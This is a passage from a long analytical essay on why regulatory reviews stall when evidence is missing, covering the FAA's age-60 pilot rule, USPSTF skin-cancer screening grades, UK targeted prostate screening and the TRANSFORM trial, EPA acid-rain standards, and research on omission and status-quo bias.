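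The panel kept the limit at 60 because nobody could tell safe older pilots from unsafe ones, not because it found 60 better than 62 or 65. It also saw that this would not change by itself, so it recommended that the FAA or another agency start systematically collecting medical and performance data for a later review to use.

In July 1982, the FAA began considering a trial in which a small, selected group of pilots would fly for airlines until age 62 while researchers collected data on them. It dropped the idea in April 1984 because it had no valid tests for choosing the group. Without such tests, it said, letting these pilots fly would pose an unacceptable risk to passengers.

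The FAA's reasoning was nearly circular. It would not run a trial with pilots over 60 until a test could reliably identify the safe ones, but the same test could have screened pilots for ordinary service, leaving little need for an age limit. The FAA could have settled for an imperfect test that removed most of the risk, but it would then have had to say how much risk it would accept to get the data, which it never did.

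The FAA would also have learned little about crashes from a trial. Suppose that 200 pilots over 60 had each flown 70 hours a month, a typical load for an airline pilot, for two years, or 336,000 hours in total. If airline pilots have one accident per million hours, this group would expect about a third of an accident, or two-thirds if age doubled the risk. In both cases the most likely result is no accidents. The accident rate and group size are invented, but the difficulty is real, and it also defeated the trial of new blood donors. A trial could have produced useful measurements of eyesight, reaction time and performance in simulators, which the 1981 panel had wanted.

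Individual pilots repeatedly asked the FAA for exemptions, but it had never granted one by the time the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (1991) defended its refusals before the Supreme Court. One group of pilots had an expert panel design a battery of tests, and also argued that their experience made up for any undetected decline. In 1988 an appeals court upheld the FAA's rejection of the tests but told it to explain its response to the argument about experience. The FAA replied that the evidence did not show that experience offset the danger, and in 1990 the court accepted this because the pilots had the burden of proof.

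### How the crash statistics went wrong

Because the major airlines had no pilots over 60, both sides argued from the accident records of other pilots. The FAA relied for years on a 1983 study by Richard Golaszewski, who found that professional pilots had substantially higher accident rates after 60. His method had a serious flaw that greatly exaggerated the rise in risk at 60.

Golaszewski's accident rates combined all kinds of flying, and airline flying is far safer than the rest. For example, a group of pilots in their fifties might fly 900,000 hours for airlines, with one accident, and 100,000 hours in private planes, with nine. Their combined rate would be 10 accidents per million hours. At 60 they would have to leave the airlines. If they kept flying their private planes as before, their rate would rise to 90 per million, although none of them had become a worse pilot.

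Wilkening found the same error in a 1977 study that helped persuade the 1981 panel to keep the limit. The panel therefore based its advice partly on a jump in accidents that the rule had produced.

In 1990 the FAA hired a contractor, Hilton Systems, to redo the work with better data, without telling it which side the results should support. The Hilton study came out in 1993, and the FAA published it the next year as a technical report, *Age 60 Study, Part III* (Kay, Hillman and colleagues, 1994). The researchers linked the FAA's medical and licensing records to the NTSB's accident files for 1976 to 1988, leaving out 1986 because many of that year's medical records had disappeared.

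Kay and colleagues listed other faults in Golaszewski's study. He had counted accidents by pilots whose medical certificates had lapsed but not the hours those pilots flew. He used ten-year age bands, which are too wide to show whether anything changes at 60. And he judged the results by eye, without statistical tests.

The new study only partly avoided the old problem, because pilots reported their total hours at medical examinations but not how many they had flown for an airline. Kay and colleagues therefore had to look for pilots who resembled airline pilots. They started with holders of the Class I medical certificate, which airline captains need but many other pilots also hold. Of the 1,694 accidents these pilots had between 1983 and 1988, only 57 happened in airline service, and 71% happened in general aviation, which is mostly private flying.

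They then narrowed the group to experienced pilots who had flown more than 700 hours in the past year, as full-time airline pilots typically do. In this group the accident rate fell with age and then levelled off, with no rise before 60. When they narrowed it further to pilots with an airline licence and a job at a major airline, age made no detectable difference to the accident rate, but they considered this result fragile because there were so few accidents.

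To study ages beyond 60, the researchers had to use private pilots, who have no age limit. They again found no significant effect of age among fairly experienced private pilots between 50 and 69, though they saw "a hint, and a hint only," of a rise after 63. They concluded that the FAA could cautiously raise the limit to 63.

Kay and colleagues acknowledged two reasons older pilots could look safer than they are. The FAA's medical and flying checks had probably removed some of the riskier pilots, so the 58-year-olds in the data were those who had kept passing. Senior pilots could also choose long routes between large airports, which involve fewer landings per hour flown, and many accidents happen during landing. Both effects push the accident rate down with age. A rise despite them would have been convincing evidence that risk increases with age, but a fall might only reflect the screening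 and the routes.

The warning about screening is sound, but it weakens the case for 63 less than it seems to. If the checks were strict enough to keep the accident rate flat up to 59, they would probably have kept removing risky pilots at 61. The FAA's best reply was that heart disease rises steeply between 55 and 65 and that its checks might miss a slow mental decline. That may be true, but the FAA needed evidence that this decline starts to cause trouble at about 60, and it had none.

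### The FAA's answer in 1995

The FAA asked for comments on the Hilton study in 1993, and the Professional Pilots Federation petitioned for the age limit's repeal. In December 1995 the FAA refused to change the limit.

The FAA had some good reasons to distrust the suggestion to raise the limit to 63. David Michaels, an epidemiologist, told the agency that accident rates were a very crude tool for studying age and health. The Hilton study covered few accidents, and it measured exposure in hours although most accidents happen during take-off and landing. Golaszewski objected that private pilots were the group least like airline pilots. He preferred to study professionals who flew outside the airlines, and he found that their accident rates rose with age. The FAA decided that so much disagreement among experts called for caution.

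It was less cautious with evidence that supported its own position. It described the Golaszewski studies at length and said that supporters of both sets of research had good points, although an appeals court had already pointed out limitations in the first Golaszewski study. It even cited higher crash rates among older car drivers, reasoning that driving and flying both take quick reactions and good judgment.

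The FAA's emphasis had also shifted since 1959. The risk of a heart attack in the cockpit had become a weaker argument for the limit, because airliners have at least two pilots and airlines had learned to train pilots to handle one. In the 1960s, five pilots around the world died in flight and their aircraft crashed, killing 148 people. United Airlines then studied the problem in simulators and introduced a rule that pilots should suspect a colleague is incapacitated if he fails to answer twice. Wilkening reports that after airlines adopted this rule in the early 1970s, no airliner crashed because a pilot was incapacitated. By 1995 the FAA was giving equal weight to subtle mental decline, which the other pilot might not notice. This concern is reasonable but much harder to disprove.

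The age limit survived because of the FAA's standard of proof. The agency said that before changing any rule, it had to be satisfied that the change would "maintain or raise the current level of safety", and it could not be sure of this for a higher age limit. Canada's test for new blood-donation rules was almost the same and just as hard to meet with immature evidence. The FAA conceded in the Federal Register that there was no obviously right scientific answer and that the basic question was how much risk the public should accept.

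On the same day, the FAA extended the limit to many commuter airlines, as the 1981 panel had advised. It gave their pilots four years before the limit applied to them, so that the airlines would not suddenly lose people they had paid to train.

### The Catch-22 in court

The Professional Pilots Federation sued the FAA, and in July 1997 the appeals court in Washington ruled against it two to one. The judges had to decide only whether the FAA had been "arbitrary and capricious", not whether 60 was the right age. That is the legal standard for overturning an agency's decision, and it favours the agency. All three judges agreed that the federal law against age discrimination in employment did not bind the FAA when it was regulating safety.

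Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the majority, admitted that the FAA "may seem to have created something of a Catch-22". The agency would not let older pilots fly until it had data showing that they flew safely, and it could not get such data unless they flew. But he did not think a regulator should have to "put his hand into the fire" from time to time to check that it is still hot. He reasoned that if the FAA was justified in imposing the rule, it was not unreasonable for the agency to say that it lacked the data to reconsider it, even though the rule was the reason the data were missing.

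Ginsburg was right that the passengers on a trial flight would bear the risk, most of them without ever knowing it. A court that ordered such flights over the regulator's objection would take on a lot of responsibility, especially as the law required the FAA to consider the airlines' duty to provide the "highest possible degree of safety".

But the comparison with fire assumes that the danger was known, which the pilots disputed. Nobody knew whether a screened pilot of 61, flying with a younger colleague, was more dangerous than a pilot of 59, and the government's own panel of experts had recommended studying such pilots. The argument could also excuse the lack of data indefinitely. The original justification in 1959 was that nobody could predict which pilots would fall ill. If that was still a good enough excuse in 1997, it would remain one for as long as the FAA learned nothing new.

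Judge Patricia Wald dissented. She accepted that a fixed age might still be the only reliable protection, but she objected to the FAA's refusal to look for the evidence it said it needed. She wrote that the agency's "complacent acceptance of this Catch-22 situation" seemed to her "the epitome of arbitrary action". An agency may normally choose what to study, but Wald thought this case was different because the rule had been in force for nearly forty years, ended the careers of healthy people and discriminated by age.

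Her strongest point was that the FAA could have collected data without putting any more passengers at risk. Several European and Asian countries let airline pilots fly past 60, and treaties obliged the United States to let some of them into its airspace. The FAA's own transition plan let commuter pilots over 60 fly for another four years. Some companies not covered by the airline rules had agreed to keep older pilots after age-discrimination suits. These pilots would all fly whether or not the FAA studied them, so the argument about fire did not apply to them. The majority partly agreed, remarking that foreign pilots might provide the comparison the FAA needed.

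Wald was probably too hopeful about how much these sources would show. There were few such pilots, and airline accidents are rare. The international limit for captains was also 60 at the time, so many of the foreign pilots over 60 would have been first officers. Boeing had let its company pilots fly until 63 for a while, and its representative told the FAA that the experience had not made the company confident in the available tests. But weak data is better than none when collecting it adds no risk for passengers, and the FAA had not even said that it would try. Wald therefore had the better argument about collecting such data, though the majority had the better one about ordering a trial.

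She also mentioned a nonscientific obstacle in a footnote. In 1996 Congress had barred the NTSB from spending any money to study the performance of pilots over 60. The ban came after the FAA's decision, so it could not excuse the FAA, but it shows that some people did not want the question studied.

### How the limit rose to 65

The FAA published four more reports in 2000, but they did not settle the matter either. One compared pilots aged 60 to 63 with younger pilots and found no significant difference in accident rates. Another added pilots with a lower class of medical certificate and found a significant rise in accident rates after 60. Wilkening dismissed the second result because it mixed airline and other flying, as Golaszewski had. She took the first as favorable to older pilots, though there may have been too few accidents to reveal a difference.

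Meanwhile, other countries were letting airline pilots fly past 60. Israel's El Al began doing so in 1990, at first only as first officers. From 1995 they could take command at cruising altitude, and from 1999 they could serve as full captains. They had medical examinations and simulator checks every four months, and in ten years the airline grounded none of them for medical reasons. Japanese researchers followed pilots over 60 for three years, and none of those pilots was involved in any of the 101 crashes in that period. By 2002, 31 of the 33 countries in or joining Europe's aviation safety body allowed airline pilots to fly until 65. None of this was a proper comparison of accident rates, and a small group of pilots will usually have no crashes whatever their age. But El Al's older pilots were flying long routes for a major airline, and the United States had no experience of that kind.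 Its only airline pilots over 60 had worked for commuter airlines, and they had to stop in December 1999.

In November 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets flight standards, raised its age limit for captains from 60 to 65, provided the other pilot was under 60. The FAA then had to let foreign captains of 64 fly into American airports while it barred Americans of the same age from doing the same job. In January 2007 it announced that it would propose the new international limit. The Air Line Pilots Association dropped its opposition that spring, and in December Congress passed the Fair Treatment for Experienced Pilots Act, which immediately raised the American limit to 65.

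The age limit was therefore raised without the medical test that the FAA had been demanding since the 1960s. Pairing an older captain with a younger colleague, which the American law still required on international flights, reduced the danger from a sudden collapse without anyone having to predict it.

American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, a period in which many pilots in their early sixties were flying. A large increase in danger is therefore very unlikely, but there were too few crashes to tell whether a pilot of 63 is slightly more or less safe than one of 58.

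The debate since then has been about raising the limit to 67, which the House of Representatives voted to do in July 2023. In February 2024 the FAA told Congress that it wanted to do more research before any increase, but American airlines have no 66-year-old pilots whose records anyone could study. The aviation law that Congress passed that May left the limit at 65. Supporters of 67 had a harder case than supporters of 65 had in 2007, because the international limit was still 65 and American pilots over that age could not have flown most international routes. The FAA can no longer raise the limit by itself, since Congress wrote the age into law in 2007.

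## Do reviews of medical screening and air pollution stall in the same way?

The bans on gay blood donors and older pilots kept people from producing the data that reviewers wanted. Rules on medical screening and air pollution rarely do that. An American doctor may check a patient's skin for cancer regardless of the official advice, and scientists can measure the acid in a lake regardless of the legal limit on sulfur. Even so, experts and officials in both fields have left rules unchanged because they lacked evidence, in one case four times in 22 years.

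### What an "I" means for doctors and insurers

The USPSTF, which advises American doctors, grades each preventive service by its net benefit and how certain the panel is of it. An A means high certainty of a substantial benefit. A B means the benefit is probably at least moderate, and a C means it is small, so doctors should offer the service only to selected patients. A D means the panel advises against the service because it has no net benefit or does harm.

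An I means that "the balance of benefits and harms cannot be determined", as the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (2023) put it in a bulletin on skin cancer. It is not a point on the scale from A to D, because a service with an I might turn out to deserve an A or a D. Cancer Health, a magazine for patients, made the easy mistake of describing the I as the lowest of the five grades.

Insurance law contains a similar mistake, because it treats an unproven service like one the panel has rejected. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most private insurers must cover services graded A or B at no charge to the patient. They have no such duty for a service that is unproven (an I) or rejected, though they may choose to pay for either. Doctors have more freedom, since the panel tells them to use their own judgment about a service with an I.

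### Four reviews of skin cancer screening

In skin cancer screening, a clinician checks the skin of someone with no symptoms and sends any suspicious mole for a biopsy. One argument for it is that melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, is very curable when caught early. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2023) gives a five-year survival rate of 99.5% for melanoma that has not spread and 31.9% for melanoma that has reached distant parts of the body. It estimates 8,000 American deaths from melanoma in 2023.

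The panel nevertheless gave screening an I in 2001, 2009, 2016 and 2023. In the first two reviews it had no study showing that routine examinations reduced deaths. By 2016 it had a study of a regional program in Germany that trained clinicians, ran a publicity campaign and examined 360,288 people within a year. Five years later melanoma deaths in the region had fallen by 49% compared with the surrounding areas. The study was not randomized, so the panel could not be sure that the screening was the cause.

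The 2023 panel had much more German data, and it made screening look worse. After ten years, the death rate in the region had risen back to about its starting level. Germany had acted on the early results and offered everyone a free examination every two years. Melanoma deaths then rose from 2.7 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, a steeper rise than in 22 other European countries. Better reporting or more sunburn decades earlier could also have raised the rate, so the rise doesn't prove that screening failed. Because Germany introduced the programme nationwide, researchers had no unscreened German regions for comparison. They had better evidence from the Australian states, which changed their blood rules at different times.

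Another German study seemed to favour screening. Among patients with melanoma, 9.5% of those who had been screened died of it within four years, compared with 22.8% of the others. Most of this gap may not reflect longer lives. If screening finds a tumour two years sooner, the patient lives two years longer after diagnosis even if he dies on the same day he would have without screening. The gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for this and for other differences between the groups.

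The panel also tried to build the case in two steps, asking first whether screening finds cancers earlier and then whether patients with earlier cancers live longer. The evidence for the second step was strong, but for the first, six studies with nearly three million people gave inconsistent results or showed no link between routine examinations and finding more cancers or finding them earlier.

Melanoma deaths are too rare for a randomized trial of ordinary size to show whether screening prevents them. The last German study covered 1.4 million people and counted 325 melanoma deaths in four years, or about 23 per 100,000. If screening prevented a fifth of such deaths, a trial would need to follow roughly three million people for four years to have a good chance of detecting the effect. A longer trial could be smaller but would still be enormous. Many people in the comparison group would also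 get examined anyway. In one survey, 81% of dermatologists and more than half of family doctors and internists said they already screened for skin cancer. A trial with a separate answer for Black Americans would need to be larger still, because melanoma is about 30 times more common in White people. That answer might well be different, because doctors often diagnose melanoma later in people with darker skin.

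An I rating can be temporary. The panel gave lung cancer screening an I in 2004 and changed it to a B in 2013, after a government-funded trial of about 53,000 heavy smokers found 20% fewer lung cancer deaths among those who had CT scans than among those who had chest X-rays. Lung cancer kills far more people than melanoma, and researchers could recruit the people most likely to get it. Skin cancer researchers have no group that is both at such high risk and as easy to identify, and in 2023 the panel was still asking for validated tools to find one.

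The USPSTF does not fund trials. It lists the studies it needs, and the 2010 law requires it to report evidence gaps to Congress every year, but the law does not require anyone to fill them.

### The British review of prostate screening

Britain has no equivalent of the I grade for insufficient evidence. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers in the four UK countries, recommends a screening programme only if published evidence shows that it would do more good than harm to the people invited. The committee may therefore advise against a programme because evidence is lacking, and ministers could easily misread that as a finding that screening is harmful. In its latest review of prostate cancer, however, the committee distinguished unusually clearly between refusals based on evidence and those based on a lack of it.

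The usual screening test for prostate cancer measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate releases into the blood. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026), about 72% of men with a raised PSA level do not have cancer, and as many as one in seven men with cancer have a normal result. The test also finds many cancers that would never have caused trouble, which doctors call overdiagnosis. This is serious because treatment can leave a man incontinent or impotent for life.

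The committee had plenty of comparative evidence about screening men in general. By 2019 researchers in a European trial had followed men for 16 years and found that repeated PSA tests cut deaths from prostate cancer by 0.18 percentage points but also led to many overdiagnosed cancers. The review had not stalled when the committee turned down screening for all men in 2020, because the committee was weighing known benefits against known harms. Later results were similar. In 2024 researchers running a British trial of a single PSA test reported that it reduced deaths by only 0.09 percentage points after 15 years. In 2025 the European researchers reported that over 23 years screening had prevented about one prostate cancer death for every 456 men invited, but had also raised the number of men diagnosed with the disease by about 30%.

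Campaigners had meanwhile asked about groups at higher risk, and the trials had much less to offer there. The committee commissioned researchers at the University of Sheffield to build a computer model that simulated dozens of programmes, starting at different ages and repeating the test at different intervals, and compared each with current practice. They counted benefits and harms in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in perfect health is one QALY, and a year spent in pain might be three-quarters of one. They valued a QALY at £20,000 and calculated each programme's net benefit:

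net benefit = £20,000 × QALYs gained − extra cost

A programme that gained 100 QALYs and cost an extra £3 million would have a net benefit of minus £1 million, even though it would have improved the men's health overall. A negative result in the model can therefore mean either that screening harms people or that it helps them too little for the money. The committee's minutes blur this distinction by stating that, "using the NICE threshold" (the value that Britain's drug-appraisal body puts on a QALY), screening "did not do more good than harm" in several groups.

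The European trial's 23-year results were a good test of the model because they came out after the researchers had built it, and they almost exactly matched its predictions of deaths and overdiagnosis. But they tested its predictions only for screening in the general population, and the researchers had no such check for smaller groups.

In draft advice published in November 2025, the committee proposed PSA tests every two years, from age 45 to 61, for men with harmful variants of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 genes, and rejected screening for everyone else (UK National Screening Committee, *UK NSC opens consultation on draft prostate cancer screening recommendation*, 2025). Nearly 1,000 people and organisations responded. Many members of the public wanted screening for all men, but the final advice was narrower than the draft. The committee dropped men with BRCA1 variants after geneticists pointed to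 published evidence that their risk was not high enough. It also limited the programme to men with a BRCA2 variant who had a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer, because the variant appears less dangerous without one.

The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) record two reasons for leaving other men out. The committee said screening was likely to cause more harm than good for men in general and for men with only a family history. For Black men, it cited "a lack of available data, which means we do not know" whether screening would help or harm them.

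Black men in Britain have about twice the usual risk of getting prostate cancer, so screening might help them more, but the large trials could not show whether the disease also progresses differently in them. American data suggested that it was more aggressive, but Black Americans may simply have reached a doctor later because of the cost. On expert advice, the Sheffield researchers assumed that it was equally aggressive in all ethnic groups. Screening Black men then had favourable results in some simulations and unfavourable results in others. The review therefore stalled on screening Black men, although it reached a reasoned decision against screening men in general.

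The government accepted the advice for England on June 2, 2026. Sharon Hodgson, a health minister, told Parliament that the programme should begin in 2027, with an IT system to invite eligible men. She also promised up to £18 million more for a trial that might fill the gaps (Hodgson, 2026). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were still considering the advice then, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men with a BRCA2 gene* (2026).

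### What TRANSFORM compares

The trial is called TRANSFORM, and it began recruiting in November 2025. In its first stage, researchers assign 16,000 men at random to usual care or to one of four kinds of check. The entry in a public trial registry, ISRCTN's *Trial of Randomised Approaches for National Screening FOR Men (TRANSFORM)* (2025), lists them:

- a PSA test, followed by a fast MRI scan if the level is at least 3 nanograms per millilitre
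- the same test, with a scan from a level of 1
- a scan for every man, without a PSA test first
- a saliva test for inherited risk, with a scan for men whose risk is high

The men are aged 50 to 74, or from 45 if they are Black or have a learning disability. Recruitment for this stage runs until June 2027. The researchers will compare how many dangerous and harmless cancers each check finds, how many biopsies it leads to and what it costs. They will also count how many men in the usual-care groups get a PSA test anyway, which would make the comparison less clear.

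The best approach then goes into a much larger second stage, which will start in 2028 and measure deaths. The registry gives its size as up to 500,000 men, but Prostate Cancer UK (2025), a charity that helps to pay for the trial, put it at up to 300,000. The stage has to be large because screening saves so few lives per thousand men. According to Prostate Cancer UK's *NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening for men with BRCA2 variant*, the extra government money brings the budget to £60 million, and researchers will invite all Black men aged 45 to 74 who have not had a recent PSA test to join the second stage.

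Campaigners think this will take too long. Prostate Cancer Research's *A Letter on the Urgent Need for Targeted Prostate Cancer Screening* complained that the system was "frozen waiting for next-generation trial data" that might take more than a decade to arrive. David Lammy, a former deputy prime minister with two older brothers who have prostate cancer, made a similar complaint in *Prostate cancer has devastated my family* in November 2026. He argued that trials that count deaths take decades, while the tests change much faster. He said only about 1,500 men were eligible for the new programme.

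He was right about the timing. By the time a trial reports, doctors may have stopped using the test it evaluated, and the committee can then say that the result does not apply to the test that replaced it. The Sheffield model partly solves this problem, because the researchers can add a new test to it without waiting for deaths, but only when good data on that test exist. They left out Stockholm3, a blood test that might spare some men an MRI scan, because the data they needed were not public and they had concerns about the quality of the data.

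Lammy's appeal to newer evidence was weaker. He noted that Cochrane had reversed its 2013 verdict and now thought PSA screening was likely to reduce deaths, but the committee already accepted that it reduces them slightly. The disagreement is over whether the reduction is worth the harm, and more data on deaths won't settle that by itself. Frank Chinegwundoh, a urologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to final recommendation from the UK National Screening Committee*, thought men could weigh the risks for themselves. Men over 50 without symptoms can already do so to some extent by asking their doctor for a PSA test, but without a programme, the men who get tested are mostly those who know to ask.

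### An index for acid lakes

In American air pollution law, the experts advise a regulator that has a legal duty to act. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set "secondary" standards, which protect things other than human health, such as lakes, crops and forests. The agency must review these standards every five years with advice from a panel of outside scientists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee.

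Power stations and vehicles give off oxides of sulfur and nitrogen, which turn into acids and reach the ground in rain, gas and dust. The acid can kill fish in lakes and strip soil of the calcium that trees need. The EPA's standards, set in 1971, limited the concentrations of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide in the air, mainly to stop the gases damaging leaves directly. In its 2012 rule, the EPA decided that the standards still prevented this direct damage but did not adequately protect lakes and streams from acid.

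A single national limit on the gases was hard to justify, because the same pollution does very different damage in different places. Limestone neutralises acid, so a lake on limestone can take a lot of it. A lake on granite, as in much of New York's Adirondack Mountains, can take very little. EPA staff had therefore designed an Aquatic Acidification Index, which estimates how much capacity to neutralise acid the water in a region has left:

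index = F1 − F2 − (F3 × nitrogen oxides in the air) − (F4 × sulfur oxides in the air)

F1 is the region's natural capacity to neutralise acid and to take up nitrogen through plants. F2 subtracts the effect of ammonia and related compounds, which the standard would not have covered. F3 and F4 convert concentrations in the air into acid reaching the ground. With invented values of 110 for F1, 10 for F2, 20 for the nitrogen term and 40 for the sulfur term, the index is 110 − 10 − 20 − 40 = 40. If the standard required at least 50, the region would have to lower the nitrogen term, the sulfur term or both by a total of 10 points.

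The EPA would have needed values for the four factors in every region of the country, but good measurements of water chemistry were patchy and the conversion factors depended heavily on computer models. It concluded that it could not tell how much protection a given value of the index would provide, so it kept the old standards and announced a five-year field programme in a few acid-sensitive regions to collect better data.

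The EPA found the existing rule inadequate but the alternative too uncertain. The blood-safety advisers had reasoned the same way two years before, when they called the lifetime ban "suboptimal" but kept it. The EPA case is not quite a stall as defined earlier, though, because the scientific committee had broadly supported the index and it was the agency that hesitated.

Environmental groups sued, arguing that the law required the EPA to replace its standards once it had found them inadequate. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. EPA* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, which had also upheld the pilots' age limit, sided with the EPA. The Clean Air Act calls for a standard that is "requisite" to protect public welfare, meaning neither stricter nor weaker than necessary. The court held that the law did not force the EPA to adopt a standard if it could not make a reasoned judgment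 about which one met that test.

The court's ruling on the index was reasonable, since it could hardly order an agency to enforce a formula whose numbers the agency did not trust. But the groups also had a fair point. The EPA had just called the old level of protection inadequate, and uncertainty about the right level was a poor reason to treat the old one as the best guess. A cruder limit might have done some good in the meantime.

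In December 2024 the EPA still chose a cruder limit over the index. It replaced the old sulfur dioxide standard with an annual average of 10 parts per billion, averaged over three years. By then scientists had better maps of where acid was falling and estimates of how much of it thousands of lakes and streams could tolerate. Sulfur pollution had also dropped steeply over two decades, mostly because of other rules for power stations, so reviewers could compare the state of the water at high and low levels of pollution in the same regions.

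Because of the same drop, the EPA expected the country to meet the new standard without further cuts, so the standard came too late to do much. The agency had also missed its five-year deadline by a wide margin, and it finished the review by a date it accepted after the Center for Biological Diversity sued it a second time. Most of its scientific advisers wanted tighter nitrogen dioxide and fine-particle standards, but the EPA left them unchanged because the link between those pollutants in the air and nitrogen on the ground was still too uncertain.

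### Who has to find the missing data

In all three cases the side that wanted change had the burden of proof, as it did with blood and pilots. None of them was a true Catch-22, though, because people could study the alternative. A rule can therefore outlast several reviews if the research is slow and expensive and the effect is small or varies from place to place.

The air standards also show that missing evidence can preserve a lax rule as well as a cautious one. Uncertainty kept the blood ban and the age limit strict, but it also kept the EPA's rule lax for another 12 years, while acid continued to fall on lakes that the agency knew were poorly protected. In screening, it is hard to say which choice is more cautious, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation can both do serious harm.

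The cases differ most in who had to produce the data. Nobody was required to produce it for skin cancer screening. The panel's 2023 list of missing studies began with the effect of screening on illness and death, which it had also lacked in 2001. The EPA assigned itself the work but had little reason to hurry until it was sued. Britain has gone furthest in arranging for the data to be produced. The government is paying for the trial, the screening committee helped to design it, and the Sheffield researchers are contracted to update their model for three more years, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *The UK NSC’s prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026). The committee has not said when it will decide again about screening Black men. Lammy asked ministers to publish a dated plan by January 2027, with a decision point when the first TRANSFORM results arrive.

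## Why does missing evidence favour the existing rule, and when is that reasonable?

In blood donation, aviation and air pollution, a lack of evidence favoured the rule already in force. Ignorance alone can't explain this, because someone who doesn't know which of two rules is safer has no reason to think the old one is. The earlier cases suggest six other causes, some of which are good reasons to keep the existing rule.

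### Who has to prove what

The most obvious cause is that committees put the burden of proof on those who want change. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) says planners commonly keep an established treatment unless they have considerable evidence that a new one is better. In effect, they treat wrongly adopting a new treatment as a worse mistake than wrongly keeping an old one, and Manski sees no intrinsic reason to do so.

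Medical researchers quantify this preference for the existing rule. They usually design a trial to have a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't real and a 10–20% chance of missing one that is. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects that statistical theory offers no rationale for these figures and that they ignore how much is at stake. The same 5% applies whether a drug might save ten lives or ten thousand.

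For safety rules, 10–20% is an optimistic estimate of the chance of missing a real improvement. The trial of bleeding treatments that Altman and Bland criticised had a 95% chance of missing the difference its investigators were looking for. If nobody has tried an alternative, a committee that requires a statistically significant result will miss any improvement the alternative would bring.

A committee can set an even harder test by choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, an approach decision theorists call maximin. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, proved that in a large class of problems a maximin decision-maker keeps the status quo whatever the data show. In their model, no amount of data completely rules out the possibility that the new policy is harmful, and if it is, anyone who might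 adopt it does worse than someone who never would. A committee that applies maximin to such a problem may therefore keep asking for research that cannot change its decision. Canada's requirement that a new blood rule be at least as safe as the old one is close to maximin if read strictly.

### Blame for acting

If the FDA had shortened the blood donor deferral in 2000 and a patient had then caught HIV from a newly eligible donor, reporters could have named the patient and the officials who changed the rule. It would have been impossible to identify a patient who suffered because a blood bank had turned away a healthy man. People tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

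Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students about an imaginary disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease but has fatal side effects. The students gave the highest death rate from the vaccine that a government should accept in a compulsory programme. Any rate below 10 saves lives overall, yet 57% of the students answered between 1 and 8, and another 23% would accept no deaths. Only 9% answered 9 or 10.

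The students then considered a version in which the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. Now 47% accepted the maximum rate of 9, although the vaccine saved the same number of lives as before. Evidently many objected to causing a death that would not otherwise have happened, even if vaccinating prevented several others. In a pilot study, one person wrote that they felt "more responsible" for a child killed by the vaccine than for one who died unvaccinated, and added that this sounded strange.

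The law sometimes draws the same distinction. Ritov and Baron used an estimate that the American vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus caused one serious permanent injury per 310,000 doses, far less damage than whooping cough alone had once done. In 1987 its only American manufacturer was setting aside 70% of the price to cover injury claims. Courts had held the producer of the Sabin polio vaccine liable for polio cases the vaccine occasionally caused, but nobody had sued the producer of the Salk vaccine, which sometimes failed to prevent polio and was less safe overall.

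A related habit is status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. *Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports it both in experiments and in university teachers' real choices of health and pension plans. Status quo bias and reluctance to act usually favour the same choice, since keeping a rule requires no action. Ritov and Baron separated the two in other experiments by describing situations in which people had to act to prevent a change. They found that reluctance to act affected responses but attachment to the status quo did not. If that holds for officials, they may keep old rules mainly because changing them would mean taking an action they could later regret.

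Ritov and Baron also found that drawing attention to missing information makes people less willing to act. They told 28 students that 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects and that no test could identify them. The overall risk was the same as before, but the average death rate that students would accept for their own child fell from 5.5 to 4.4. It fell to 3.2 when the description mentioned a particular chemical in the child's body. When the unidentifiable group was instead susceptible to the disease, the average did not change. In a further experiment with 30 students, 18 became less willing to vaccinate when told of a group at risk from the vaccine, and only 3 became more willing. When told of a group at risk from the disease, 8 became less willing and 10 more willing.

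The students therefore treated missing knowledge about the effects of acting as a reason not to act, and ignored a similar gap about the effects of doing nothing. Advisory bodies are prone to the same mistake because part of their job is to list research gaps. In 2010, for example, the health department asked the blood advisers only about gaps in the case for change.

It is less certain how far these results apply to expert committees. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a review that pooled 49 effects from 21 samples, found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It also reported that the bias was weaker for decisions than for judgments of blame, and found some signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones. *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and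 critical care medicine* found that bias can also affect experts, using imaginary cases given to lung and intensive-care specialists. An option that preserved the status quo shifted their choices in two cases (71% against 53%, and 50% against 29%), but made no significant difference in a case about tube feeding.

In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb questioned whether the vaccination studies show a bias at all. Ritov and Baron themselves wrote that most of their subjects showed none, though this is hard to reconcile with the answers in their first experiment. They also wrote that people in positions of responsibility can show the opposite bias. This might help explain why regulators impose rules quickly after a disaster and lift them slowly. However, all these experiments tested individuals, and a committee whose 15 members share the blame may behave differently.

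### Why the missing data stay missing

Bias and the burden of proof would matter less if the evidence gradually improved, but often it doesn't. One reason is that critics of an old rule propose the best replacement they can think of, so committees often have to compare the rule with a new idea that has no track record. Individual screening was such an idea for the blood advisers in 2010.

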